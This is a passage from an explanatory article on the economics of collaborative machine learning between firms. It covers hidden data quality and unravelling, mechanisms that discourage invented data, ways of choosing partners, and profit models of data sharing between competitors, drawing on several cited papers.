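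Finding a core-stable exchange can take extremely long in the worst case, even when one is guaranteed to exist. But in Song and colleagues' simulations, the number of steps grew only in proportion to the number of participants, so the calculation should be manageable for the handful of companies in a typical industrial group.

All these exchange models leave out competition. *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (2026) notes that they assume that an exchange affects no one outside it and that a rival's more accurate model does no harm. In the example, one-for-one exchange lowers the low-cost plant's loss by 0.035 and the high-cost plant's by 0.117. If the two sell to the same customers, the low-cost plant may well decide that its small reduction in loss isn't worth helping a competitor.

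## Hidden data quality, false reports and the choice of partners

Quotas and one-for-one exchanges are based on the number of samples, but usually only the plant that took the measurements knows how good the data are. This can lead to adverse selection, in which plants with good data leave because the others cannot tell good data from bad and treat both alike. The economist George Akerlof described this pattern for used cars in 1970. Buyers who cannot judge a car offer a price for average quality, so owners of good cars don't sell. The average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and owners of the next-best cars withdraw too.

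### Five plants that leave one by one

Suppose five plants with the same true average (b² = 0) have each measured 50 lifetimes, but with different care, so their noise variances s² are 10, 15, 25, 50 and 200. Each plant knows its own variance, but the server has no access to it and weights all plants equally. With k plants in the pool, the joint error is the sum of their variances divided by 50k².

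| Plants in the pool | Joint error | Local error of the most accurate member |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.240 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 0.363 | 0.300 |
| 3 | 0.611 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1.250 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 4.000 | 4.000 |

At first, only the most accurate plant loses by taking part. The second most accurate has a local error of 0.30, so it gains from joining the pool, whose error is 0.24. But once the most accurate plant leaves, the joint error rises to 0.363, which is worse than the second plant's local error, so that plant leaves too. This continues until only the plant with the worst data remains.

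No plant would leave if the server knew the variances, because weighting each plant by its precision would give all five an error of 0.086, less than half the best plant's own error. The two most accurate plants could also pair up and reach an error of 0.125, but the noisiest plant would then have a reason to claim to be accurate and join them.

In this example, the group breaks up only if data quality differs greatly between plants. If the noisiest plant had a variance of 50 instead of 200, the error of the full pool would be 0.12 and every plant would stay.

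### Why even small differences can be enough

Capitaine, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning*, prove a harsher result for a server that decides how much data to request from each participant. They describe participant j's data quality by an index θ_j, the most by which a model's error on j's data can differ from its error on the task everyone cares about. A low index means good data. With N samples in the pool, the joint model's error exceeds the best achievable one by at most

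2·[α/(1 + N)^γ + β + θ]

with high probability. Here θ is the average index, weighted by number of samples, and α, β and γ are constants of the learning problem. More samples shrink the first term but leave θ unchanged, so θ acts like a systematic error.

If the server knows every θ_j, it can let everyone join and request data only from the participants with the best data. It asks each of these contributors for as much data as they can give without being worse off than if they trained alone. Among these contributors, those with worse data gain more from the joint model, so the server can ask them for more.

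This gives participants a reason to lie when the server has to rely on what they declare. A participant that claims better data is asked for less, so every contributor claims the best possible quality. If the claims were true, the requests would leave each contributor exactly as well off as it would be alone. Because the claims are false, the joint model is worse than promised, in proportion to the average exaggeration. A participant that exaggerated also has a worse local model than the server assumed, so it still wants to stay if it exaggerated at least as much as the average. The participant with the best data exaggerates least, so it is better off alone unless all exaggerate equally.

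Suppose three contributors have indices of 0, 2 and 4, and all claim 0. The average exaggeration is 2, so the first leaves. The average for the other two is 3, so the second leaves, and only the participant with the worst data remains. Capitaine and colleagues prove that at every equilibrium in which participants do not choose at random, the group is either empty or contains only the worst participant. Any difference in quality is enough to cause this, because the server's requests use up the whole benefit of joining. The five plants above could tolerate moderate differences because they kept that benefit. An organiser that suspects hidden quality problems should therefore leave its best contributors a clear gain instead of asking for as much as they would accept.

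### Checking a few samples first

Payments could make honest declarations worthwhile by charging or compensating each participant for its effect on the others. At least one participant would have to receive money, however, and Capitaine and colleagues look for a solution without payments. They replace the declarations with a check:

1. Each participant decides only whether to join.
2. Everyone who joins sends the server a few samples, and the server estimates their quality by comparing them with a few samples from the target task.
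3. The server requests further samples according to these estimates. It treats each participant's data as slightly better than estimated, and the others' as slightly worse, so that an estimation error does not lead it to ask for too much.
4. The server trains the joint model on the samples it has collected.

When the model sorts cases into two classes, such as worn and usable tools, the server can compare a participant's samples with the target samples by reversing all the participant's labels and mixing the two sets. If both sets originally followed the same rule, the reversed labels contradict the target data and no classifier can fit the mixture. If a classifier fits it well, the participant's data must differ from the target data.

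With high probability, no participant can then do better by staying out if all the others join. Participants don't need to know the quality of their own data, but everyone must hand over some actual samples, and the server needs reliable data of its own. The number of test samples is also limited, and the limit falls as the possible range of quality widens, so the check is weakest where it matters most. The check also assumes that the test samples are typical, but a plant could send its most careful measurements. Eli Lilly's interviews with applicants to TuneLab serve a similar purpose without this weakness, but they take more effort.

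### Invented measurements

A participant can also make data up. Under the quotas of 100 and 50 samples from the earlier example, the high-cost plant could measure five inserts, fit a bell curve to the results and send 50 numbers drawn from it. The joint estimate would then have an error of 0.29 instead of 0.067, nearly three times what the low-cost plant achieves alone. The high-cost plant avoids this error because it knows which numbers it invented and can subtract them from the joint estimate. Its own loss, which includes the cost of measuring, falls from 0.267 to 0.115.

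Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation*, designed a rule that makes honesty the best choice for each participant if the others are honest. All participants have the same true average, noise variance and cost per sample. For each plant, the server does the following:

1. It draws a random batch from the other plants' samples, as large as one plant's quota, and passes it on unchanged.
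2. It compares the average of the plant's own submission with the average of this batch.
3. It adds random noise to the rest of the others' samples before passing them on. The variance of the noise is proportional to the square of the difference between the two averages.
4. It tells the plant this variance, so that the plant can weight the noisy samples correctly.

A plant that measures too little or invents numbers will probably submit data that differ more from the other plants' data, and receive worse data in return. If 25 plants each have s² = 10 and a cost of 0.001 per sample, each plant's quota is 20 samples.

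| Arrangement | Samples in total | Average loss per plant |
|---|---|---|
| Each plant alone | 2,500 | 0.200 |
| Open pool with free-riding | 100 | 0.104 |
| Cross-checked submissions | 500 | at most 0.080 |
| Best possible | 500 | 0.040 |

The total loss is guaranteed to be at most twice the lowest possible. It can exceed the minimum because honest plants are punished for chance differences. The averages of two honest plants with 20 samples typically differ by about an hour, so each plant receives substantial noise on 460 of the other plants' 480 samples. A plant that submits invented data three hours off receives about ten times as much noise. In groups of up to four, Chen and colleagues' method needs no noise. Four plants would measure 25 inserts each and pool the results, for a loss of 0.125.

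Like weights based on agreement, this check penalises an honest plant with unusual machines. At b² = 0.6, that plant's expected noise variance would be roughly 60% higher. If every plant adds the same constant to its data, no submission looks suspicious.

### When costs and data differ

Participants with different costs are harder to treat fairly. If one of the 25 plants could measure more cheaply than the others, total loss would be lowest if it measured all 500 inserts. At a cost of 0.001 per sample, its own loss would then be 0.52, compared with 0.20 if it worked alone. In *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents*, Clinton, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore start from the plan with the lowest total loss among those that leave nobody worse off than working alone. Even under that plan, the plant with the lowest cost may gain nothing while the others get all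 the benefit. They show that a group can choose a more even division at a higher total loss and enforce it with the same kind of check.

Enforcement is also harder when one plant supplies most of the data, because the server has too little from the others to check it against. Clinton and colleagues have some high-cost participants contribute more data for comparison. With m participants, the total loss is then at most √m times that of the starting plan, or five times for 25 plants. If every participant gains from sharing each kind of data separately, the loss is also at most eight times that of the starting plan, a tighter limit only for groups of more than 64. Clinton and colleagues also prove that for some combinations of costs, no rule can avoid a loss that grows with √m.

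All these guarantees assume that the other participants are honest. Clinton and colleagues show that, without this assumption, if honesty must be a participant's best choice whatever the others do, or if the participant must never lose out whatever they do, its loss cannot fall below half of what it would be alone, however large the group. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (2026) proposes an arrangement in which firms always do best by truthfully reporting how much data they have, but this does not show whether the data are accurate.

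Comparing averages is also unreliable for data that don't follow a bell curve, such as records of whether a part is defective. Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing*, simulated yes-or-no data and found that a participant could improve its score by adding invented records. In their alternative, the server picks one of the others' data points at random, uses the participant's submission to predict what share of the others' data lies below that point, and scores the participant on how close the prediction is. The server already makes the best possible prediction from genuine data, so adding more genuine data improves the prediction on average and adding invented data does not.

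This exact version requires a prior assumption about what the data could look like. A simpler version doesn't, but participants could still gain slightly by lying, though less as the pool grows. The researchers tested the simpler version on text by having one participant add 500 imitations, written by a small language model, to its 500 genuine sentences. Its penalty rose from 0.0003 to 0.0011. Standard statistical tests also detected the imitations, but they aren't guaranteed to catch cleverer ones. For images and text, the server must first choose which features to compare, and a fake could go undetected if it chooses poorly. The method also assumes that all participants draw their data from the same source.

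### A factory that misreports its stock

Whether a participant gains from lying can also depend on how its partner reacts. In *Sharing is caring*, Wang, Wang and Sobey (2026) simulated a factory and a retailer, each controlled by its own learning program. The factory could tell the retailer how much stock it had, say nothing, or report a random number. They ran each experiment ten times. The table gives average rewards, which are sales revenue minus costs and penalties for running out of stock. Customers bought about ten units a day under high demand and two under low demand.

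| What the factory reports | Factory, high demand | Retailer, high demand | Factory, low demand | Retailer, low demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,696 | −373 | 43 | −95 |
| The truth | 1,693 | −376 | 72 | −191 |
| A random number | 1,711 | −376 | −6 | −139 |

When demand was high, lying earned the factory 0.9% more than silence, a difference so small that it could be due to chance. The retailer had to order a lot whatever the factory reported, so false reports hardly affected it. When demand was low, the retailer had more choice, and lying left the factory worse off than either silence or honesty.

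The factory's honesty did not help the retailer when demand was low, though. When the retailer knew the factory's level, it held less stock and ran out more often. The researchers also tried a version in which each side paid a penalty when the other ran out. The factory's reward when it was honest then rose to 110, and the two sides together earned 22, compared with 8 when the factory stayed silent. Wang and colleagues conclude that truth benefits both sides, but for the retailer this is true only when compared with silence without the shared penalties. With the penalties, the retailer earned 3 when the factory stayed silent and −88 when it told the truth.

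The lies were random numbers, so the simulation gives little evidence about a factory that chooses its lies carefully. When the program could choose between truth, silence and lying, it did not find the best policy. Under low demand it lied 40% of the time, although lying was the worst option. The experiment concerns stock reports, not training data, but the same reasoning applies to joint training. False data do little harm to a sender that can remove their effect from the result, and more to a sender that depends on decisions its partners base on them.

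### Judging a partner before committing

A data-rich company wants to know whether a partner's data are useful before it pays for contracts and security reviews, but finding out normally requires the data exchange it has not yet agreed to. Haghifam, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Combine Our Data?*, study what two parties can learn without showing each other their records or trusting a third party.

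Two parties want to know how many mistakes the best single classifier of an agreed type would make on their combined data. Their test accepts the partnership if the number is zero and rejects it if the number is at least t, in each case with probability at least 90%. It has no guarantee for numbers in between. The parties' messages satisfy differential privacy, so changing any single record barely changes what the other party sees. The parameter ε sets the strength of this protection, with smaller values being stricter. If a trusted third party counted the mistakes and added a little noise, t would be proportional to 1/ε for any type of classifier.

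For a rule with a single limit, two parties can do almost as well by themselves. Suppose plant A has recorded only the cutting forces at which inserts survived, and plant B only those at which they broke. They want to know whether one force limit separates the two:

1. A keeps its t/2 highest forces and B its t/2 lowest. If one limit fits all the records, A's selected forces all lie below B's. If every limit makes at least t mistakes, they all lie above B's.
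2. The plants number the possible force values and write the numbers in binary. A million possible values need 20 digits.
3. They look for the digit at which the two selections separate by comparing noisy counts of records that share the same first digits. Each comparison halves the remaining range, so about five are enough.
4. Further noisy counts show which selection is lower.

Each comparison uses up some of the privacy budget, so it helps that the search needs few. The smallest t grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of possible values, and the researchers prove that no method can do much better.

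Classifiers that add up several weighted inputs are much harder to test. The parties start from a public list of candidate classifiers and repeatedly remove groups that make too many mistakes on one party's data. If a common classifier exists, it probably stays on the list, and if there is a large conflict, the list becomes empty. For this method, t is roughly proportional to d³, where d is the number of inputs, and for some kinds of data t must grow at least in proportion to d. For smaller datasets, each party can instead release a small artificial dataset. With 30 inputs, 10,000 records per plant, a million possible records and ε = 1, the formula for that method gives a t of about 3,500, if its unknown constant is one. The plants could then reliably detect a conflict only if it affects more than a sixth of their 20,000 records. In the first method, t does not grow with the number of records,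 so two data-rich plants could detect a conflict that affects a much smaller share.

The test also has important limits. Two identical datasets pass, although neither plant would learn anything from the other. Honest plants with a few wrong labels make more than zero mistakes, which puts them in the range where the test gives no guarantee. A plant could also run the test on invented records.

### Similar or complementary partners

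A simpler way to choose partners is to look for similar data. Fuentes, Xu and Chen (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Dataset Combination*, encrypt two hospitals' patient records and train a model on them to predict which hospital each record came from. The less accurate the model, the more similar the data, and the hospitals see only the final score. They tested the method on 12 American hospitals, with the aim of predicting deaths in intensive care. Each hospital had 1,500 records of its own and added 1,500 from each partner it chose.

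With one partner, 10 of the 12 hospitals improved, and with two or three partners all 12 did. The median gain with three partners was 0.020 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Choosing partners by patients' age, sex or race gave median gains of 0.008 to 0.014 and made some hospitals worse off. Each test used only 400 records, so a gain of 0.020 at any one hospital could be chance, but the pattern across hospitals is encouraging. The method assumes that nobody enters false data. All the hospitals had the same number of records, so the experiment does not show what a data-rich hospital would gain.

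*The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* makes a related argument that close competitors can gain the most accuracy by pooling data, because their data describe the same task and each gets a larger sample. By contrast, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Know Your Data to Harness Federated Machine Learning* advises companies to choose partners according to what their own data lack. A company with few samples should look within its industry, and one with many samples but few variables should look outside it. In one example, the insurer Zurich improved its predictions by 30% with data from the telecoms company Orange. The article offers management advice and examples, but does not test whether a more similar partner would have helped Zurich less.

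A calculation shows why both can be right. Suppose the lifetimes of individual inserts have variance s² = 10, of which differences in workpiece hardness account for 4. The plants do not record hardness, but their steel supplier does. The table gives the expected squared error when a plant predicts the life of its next insert.

| Plant | Alone | With 4,000 lifetimes from an identical plant | With hardness data for its own workpieces |
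|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 lifetimes | 10.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 lifetimes | 12.5 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

As in the pooling formula, extra lifetimes help only the small plant. The hardness data help the large plant because they account for variation that it could not explain before. With only four lifetimes, the small plant cannot estimate the effect of hardness, and trying to do so makes its predictions worse.

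So complementary data matter more than similar data for a participant that already has many samples, but not for every participant. Choosing partners by similarity score can rule out the most useful one. If one plant has only recordings of good parts and another only recordings of defects, a model can easily tell their records apart, so their similarity score is low, although neither plant can train a useful detector alone. The test by Haghifam and colleagues would accept this pair if one classifier fits both datasets. But it would not help a plant decide about the steel supplier, because it compares records that contain the same variables.

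## Sharing between companies that compete

When a plant's predictions improve, a rival that sells to the same customers may lose out, though the plant's steel supplier does not. A company with more data can end up with a better model but a smaller profit if joint training improves its rival's model more than its own. A European Union document that Song and colleagues quote lists "the fear of losing a competitive edge" as one reason why companies share little data.

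*Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* describes the problem with a simple market model. Customers choose between firms in proportion to the accuracy of the firms' models, then buy if the offer suits them, so a firm's profit is its market share times its model's accuracy. If two firms' own models are 80% and 60% accurate, the firm with the better model has 57% of the market and a profit of 0.457. If joint training gives both firms a model that is 84% accurate, that firm's share falls to 50% and its profit to 0.42, while the other firm's profit rises from 0.257 to 0.42.

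### Two firms that set prices

Most industrial firms also choose their prices, and a firm with a better product can charge more. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning and Free-riding in a Competitive Market*, include this in a model with two firms, A and B. If A sells q_A units and B sells q_B, the price that A can charge is

p_A = v_A − q_A − γ·q_B

Here v_A is the quality of A's product, and γ measures how easily customers switch between the products. The products do not compete when γ = 0 and are almost interchangeable when γ is near 1. Quality is a fixed starting level plus an improvement f that grows with the training data, with diminishing returns. Production costs are zero.

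1. Solving the two price equations for the quantities gives A's sales: q_A = [v_A − p_A − γ(v_B − p_B)]/(1 − γ²).
2. A maximises p_A·q_A. For a given price of B, its best price is [v_A − γ(v_B − p_B)]/2.
3. B does the same. When both prices are best replies to each other, p_A = [(2 − γ²)·v_A − γ·v_B]/(4 − γ²).
4. A's profit is then p_A²/(1 − γ²).

A's price and profit rise with its own quality and fall with B's. Joint training therefore pays for A exactly when

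(2 − γ²)·(A's quality gain) > γ·(B's quality gain)

Suppose both products start at a quality of 10 and f is the square root of the number of recordings in thousands. A has 16,000 recordings and B has 9,000, so training alone gives them qualities of 14 and 13. Training together on all 25,000 recordings gives both a quality of 15. The table gives each value before and after joint training.

| | Price | Units sold | Profit |
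|---|---|---|---|
| Similar products (γ = 0.9), firm A | 1.55 → 1.36 | 8.2 → 7.2 | 12.7 → 9.8 |
| Similar products (γ = 0.9), firm B | 0.90 → 1.36 | 4.7 → 7.2 | 4.3 → 9.8 |
| Different products (γ = 0.5), firm A | 4.80 → 5.00 | 6.4 → 6.7 | 30.7 → 33.3 |
| Different products (γ = 0.5), firm B | 4.20 → 5.00 | 5.6 → 6.7 | 23.5 → 33.3 |

When the products are similar, A loses 23% of its profit even though its product has improved. Total sales grow by 11%, but A no longer has the quality lead that let it charge more than B. When the products differ more, A keeps most of its customers whatever B does, and better quality also brings new buyers into the market. A then gains 8.5% and B gains 42%. A breaks even at γ ≈ 0.73.

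The more data A has compared with B, the weaker competition must be for A to gain from training together. In one of Meng and colleagues' numerical experiments, B has 10 units of data and f is again a square root. Their condition implies that A gains only if γ is below about 0.48 when A has 30 units of data, and below about 0.13 when A has 100. They also prove that customers are better off whenever both firms want to train together.

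They also find that both firms contribute all their data once they have agreed to join. Unlike in the earlier examples, neither firm free-rides, because the data already exist and cost nothing to contribute. The result also assumes that firms cannot hold back recordings and use them to improve the joint model privately.

### Starting quality and the ability to use a joint model

Starting quality doesn't affect the condition for A because joint training improves a poor product as much as a good one. Meng, Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Federated learning and information sharing between competitors with different training effectiveness*, instead find that firms never train together when starting quality is high. When it is low, joint training is more likely if the firms have little data and differ little in training effectiveness, meaning how much they get out of training. The market then grows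 enough to outweigh the stronger competition. Since the two papers disagree, a company should be wary of any general rule about starting quality.

In the example, with γ = 0.5, sharing raises A's profit as long as B's quality gain is less than 3.5 times A's. If B's engineers can use the joint model better and reach a quality of 17 instead of 15, B's quality rises by 4 and A's by 1, and A's profit falls from 30.7 to 29.9. A partner with less data can therefore reduce A's profit if its training effectiveness is high enough.

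### How much data the rival must bring

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, assume that a better model lowers production costs, for example because a taxi company schedules its drivers better. For firms that set prices, this leads to the same condition as above. They also consider firms that decide how much to produce and let the market set the price, which is closer to the situation of a factory with fixed capacity. The condition then becomes

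2·(A's gain) > γ·(B's gain)

This is easier to meet, because firms that have committed to an output do not undercut each other as strongly. In the example with γ = 0.9, A would gain slightly from joint training if the firms chose quantities, but it loses 23% when they choose prices.

Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that a firm should share only with a competitor that holds at least a certain share of their combined data. If the part of the cost that data can remove is proportional to 1/n, the formulas give these minimum shares:

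| Similarity of the products | Firms choose quantities | Firms choose prices |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | 33% | 35% |
| γ = 0.9 | 40% | 47% |

By this measure, a company with 90% of the data should not share everything with its rival in any of these markets. The threshold is slightly lower for harder learning tasks, where extra data keep helping for longer. If costs fall with 1/√n, the 33% threshold becomes 31%. If the products complement each other, so that higher sales of one help the other, sharing always pays.

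A firm can also share part of its data. Tsoy and Konstantinov calculate the bargain two firms would strike if they choose quantities and the savings from data are small compared with their margins. The smaller firm always shares everything. With γ = 0.8 and costs that fall with 1/n, the larger firm shares the following:

| Smaller firm's data, compared with the larger firm's | Share of its data the larger firm gives |
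|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 80% | 85% |
| 90% | 100% |

A firm with a tenth of its rival's data would share all of it and receive enough in return to enlarge its own dataset by about 1.3%. Both firms would still profit, since a small firm gains a lot from a few extra samples. But the large firm would have to know exactly how good its rival's data are, and the smaller firm may find the terms insulting.

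### Keeping market shares constant

*Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* proposes a contract that raises every firm's accuracy by the same percentage. The firm with the most data receives everyone else's, and the others receive just enough to match its percentage gain. In the example where two firms start at 80% and 60% accuracy, the larger firm reaches 84%, a relative gain of 5%, so the smaller one gets enough data to reach 63%. Their market shares stay the same and both profits rise by 5%.

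The researchers tested the contract on hotel bookings from the travel site Expedia, which they divided among two to ten simulated firms. Profits rose by 8% to 68%, with the largest gains when the prediction task was hard and the firms had similar amounts of data. The 8% came from a two-firm case where the larger firm held only about 62% of the data, and a company with 95% would gain far less. The model also holds prices fixed, so it leaves out the price cuts that hurt firm A above.

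### Industries that learn by deploying machines

Some products improve as customers use them. Warehouse robots, for example, record data that their maker can use to train the next version, so the technology improves faster when more robots are in use. In *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries*, Tong and Manea (July 2026) model two identical firms that install robots in two periods. If the firms share data, both learn from all the robots, and otherwise each learns only from its own.

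If the price of the robots' output is fixed, sharing always raises the firms' combined profit, but it does not always lead them to install more robots early. Sharing makes robots more productive later, which gives each firm a reason to install more now, but each can also rely on the other's data and install fewer. The firms install more early if extra data still help a lot once they have pooled their records, and fewer if the technology has nearly stopped improving by then. A single owner of both firms would install more robots, both early and later, than two firms that share. At the same fleet size, the data from an extra robot are worth twice as much to that owner because they improve both fleets.

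Competition can cancel the benefit for the firms. Sharing makes both firms' robots more productive, so they produce more and the price falls. When fleet sizes are fixed, Tong and Manea show that the firms gain only if total industry revenue rises. Suppose sharing makes each robot 20% more productive:

- If customers respond strongly to price (an elasticity of 2), the price falls by 9% and revenue rises by 10%.
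- If they buy nearly the same amount at any price (an elasticity of 0.5), the price falls by 31% and revenue falls by 17%.

In the second case, lower prices give customers more than the entire gain from sharing, so the firms would refuse to share. Results are similarly divided in simulations where firms also choose their fleets. Sharing is profitable but slightly reduces early deployment in markets that can absorb much more output. In other markets, it increases early deployment but lowers profits, so the firms would not agree to it. Tong and Manea therefore warn against general rules that force companies to share data.

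These results explain when a whole industry gains, but they don't directly show whether a data-rich firm would, because the two firms are identical. A firm with many more robots would provide most of the learning, and Tong and Manea suggest that others might then free-ride on it.

### Plants of one company and independent firms

The calculation changes if A and B are plants of the same company. At γ = 0.9, the owner would set the two prices together, and joint training would raise its profit from 49.2 to 59.2. In this model, a better product at either plant always raises the owner's profit, so the owner has no reason to hold back plant A's data to protect A's lead over B.

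Plant A may still lose by taking part. Its manager may have to pay for cleaning and labelling data that mainly help plant B, or the two plants may compete for the same production orders. Head office can compensate plant A by adjusting its budget or by rewarding its manager for the savings at plant B. It can also inspect both plants' sensors, which makes hidden differences in data quality less of a problem. Finally, it can let plant A keep its local model where that model is better.

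Independent firms have no head office to compensate those that lose from sharing. A firm that loses customers because its rival has improved can recover the loss only if it has agreed on compensation beforehand, and the rival has no interest in helping it measure the loss. *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* shows that when customers respond gradually to differences in accuracy, there may be no core-stable arrangement, meaning that some group can always do better with a separate deal. If the members of each group divide their revenue equally, a stable arrangement always exists. They then behave partly like one company, which is also why competition authorities would probably object.

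### What rivals can agree on

Rivals can limit joint training to tasks that do not affect their competition. A model that predicts tool wear can affect competition even though customers never see it, because if it lowers the cost of each part, the rival can cut its price. A saving that doesn't depend on output, such as lower fixed costs for building maintenance or safety checks, doesn't change the best prices in the pricing model. Both firms then gain, however unequal the savings are, unless the rival would otherwise have left the market.

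A data-rich company can also look for partners outside its market. MIT Sloan Management Review describes a large bank that improved its predictions of loan defaults by about 10% with data from a telecoms company. For networks with many members, *Cooperate to Compete* (Nguyen, Van Huynh and Pham, 2026) reviews a method that applies the same idea by sorting participants so that nobody contributes to a competitor or to a competitor's supporters.

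Rivals that train together can sign a contract that defines who owns the joint model and what each may use it for. The drug companies that trained OpenFold3 defined ownership this way. Suppose A lets B use the joint model only for products that A does not sell. At γ = 0.9, A's profit then rises from 12.7 to 19.6, while B's profit from the competing product falls from 4.3 to 2.0. B would agree only if it gained more than 2.3 in its other markets. The contract would also have to cover what happens after a member leaves, since a company can't easily discard what it has learned from the model.

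*Coopetition in Heterogeneous Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Dachille and Liu, 2024) models an established company deciding whether to train with a newcomer. In the paper's tests on three public datasets, joint training improved the models even when the companies' data differed greatly, but the companies sometimes refused because their rival would benefit too. Large differences in data could also lead the established company to sell less before the newcomer arrived. Before signing a contract with the current members, a data-rich company should therefore check who can join later.

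The rival can also pay A to join. In the example with γ = 0.9, A loses 2.9 and B gains 5.5, so any payment between these amounts makes both better off. Meng and colleagues prove that payment makes a difference only at intermediate levels of competition. Below γ ≈ 0.73, A joins without payment, and above about 0.95, B's gain is too small to cover A's loss. At γ = 0.96, A loses 5.0 and B gains only 3.8, because competition between two equally good and nearly identical products drives prices down. The payment rules discussed earlier reward a participant for improving the joint model. Between rivals, the payment must also cover lost sales, which are much harder to estimate.

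Nguyen and colleagues propose that, in each pair of participants, the one whose model has the higher error on its own data pays the other. In their experiments on three image datasets, participants could generate artificial data to improve the joint model. They generated less when competition was stronger and more when payments were higher. As with loss-based weights, though, a plant with easy cases or a faulty gauge could have a low error and be paid by plants with better data.

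The form of payment also matters, because a fee for each unit B sells raises B's costs and therefore its price, while a fixed sum does not. Both firms might like the per-unit fee, though their customers would pay more, and a competition authority might see it as an agreement to keep prices high. American companies also face uncertainty about the rules. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission were revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in July 2026. The previous version dates from 2000, before algorithmic pricing and AI platforms changed how companies exchange information.
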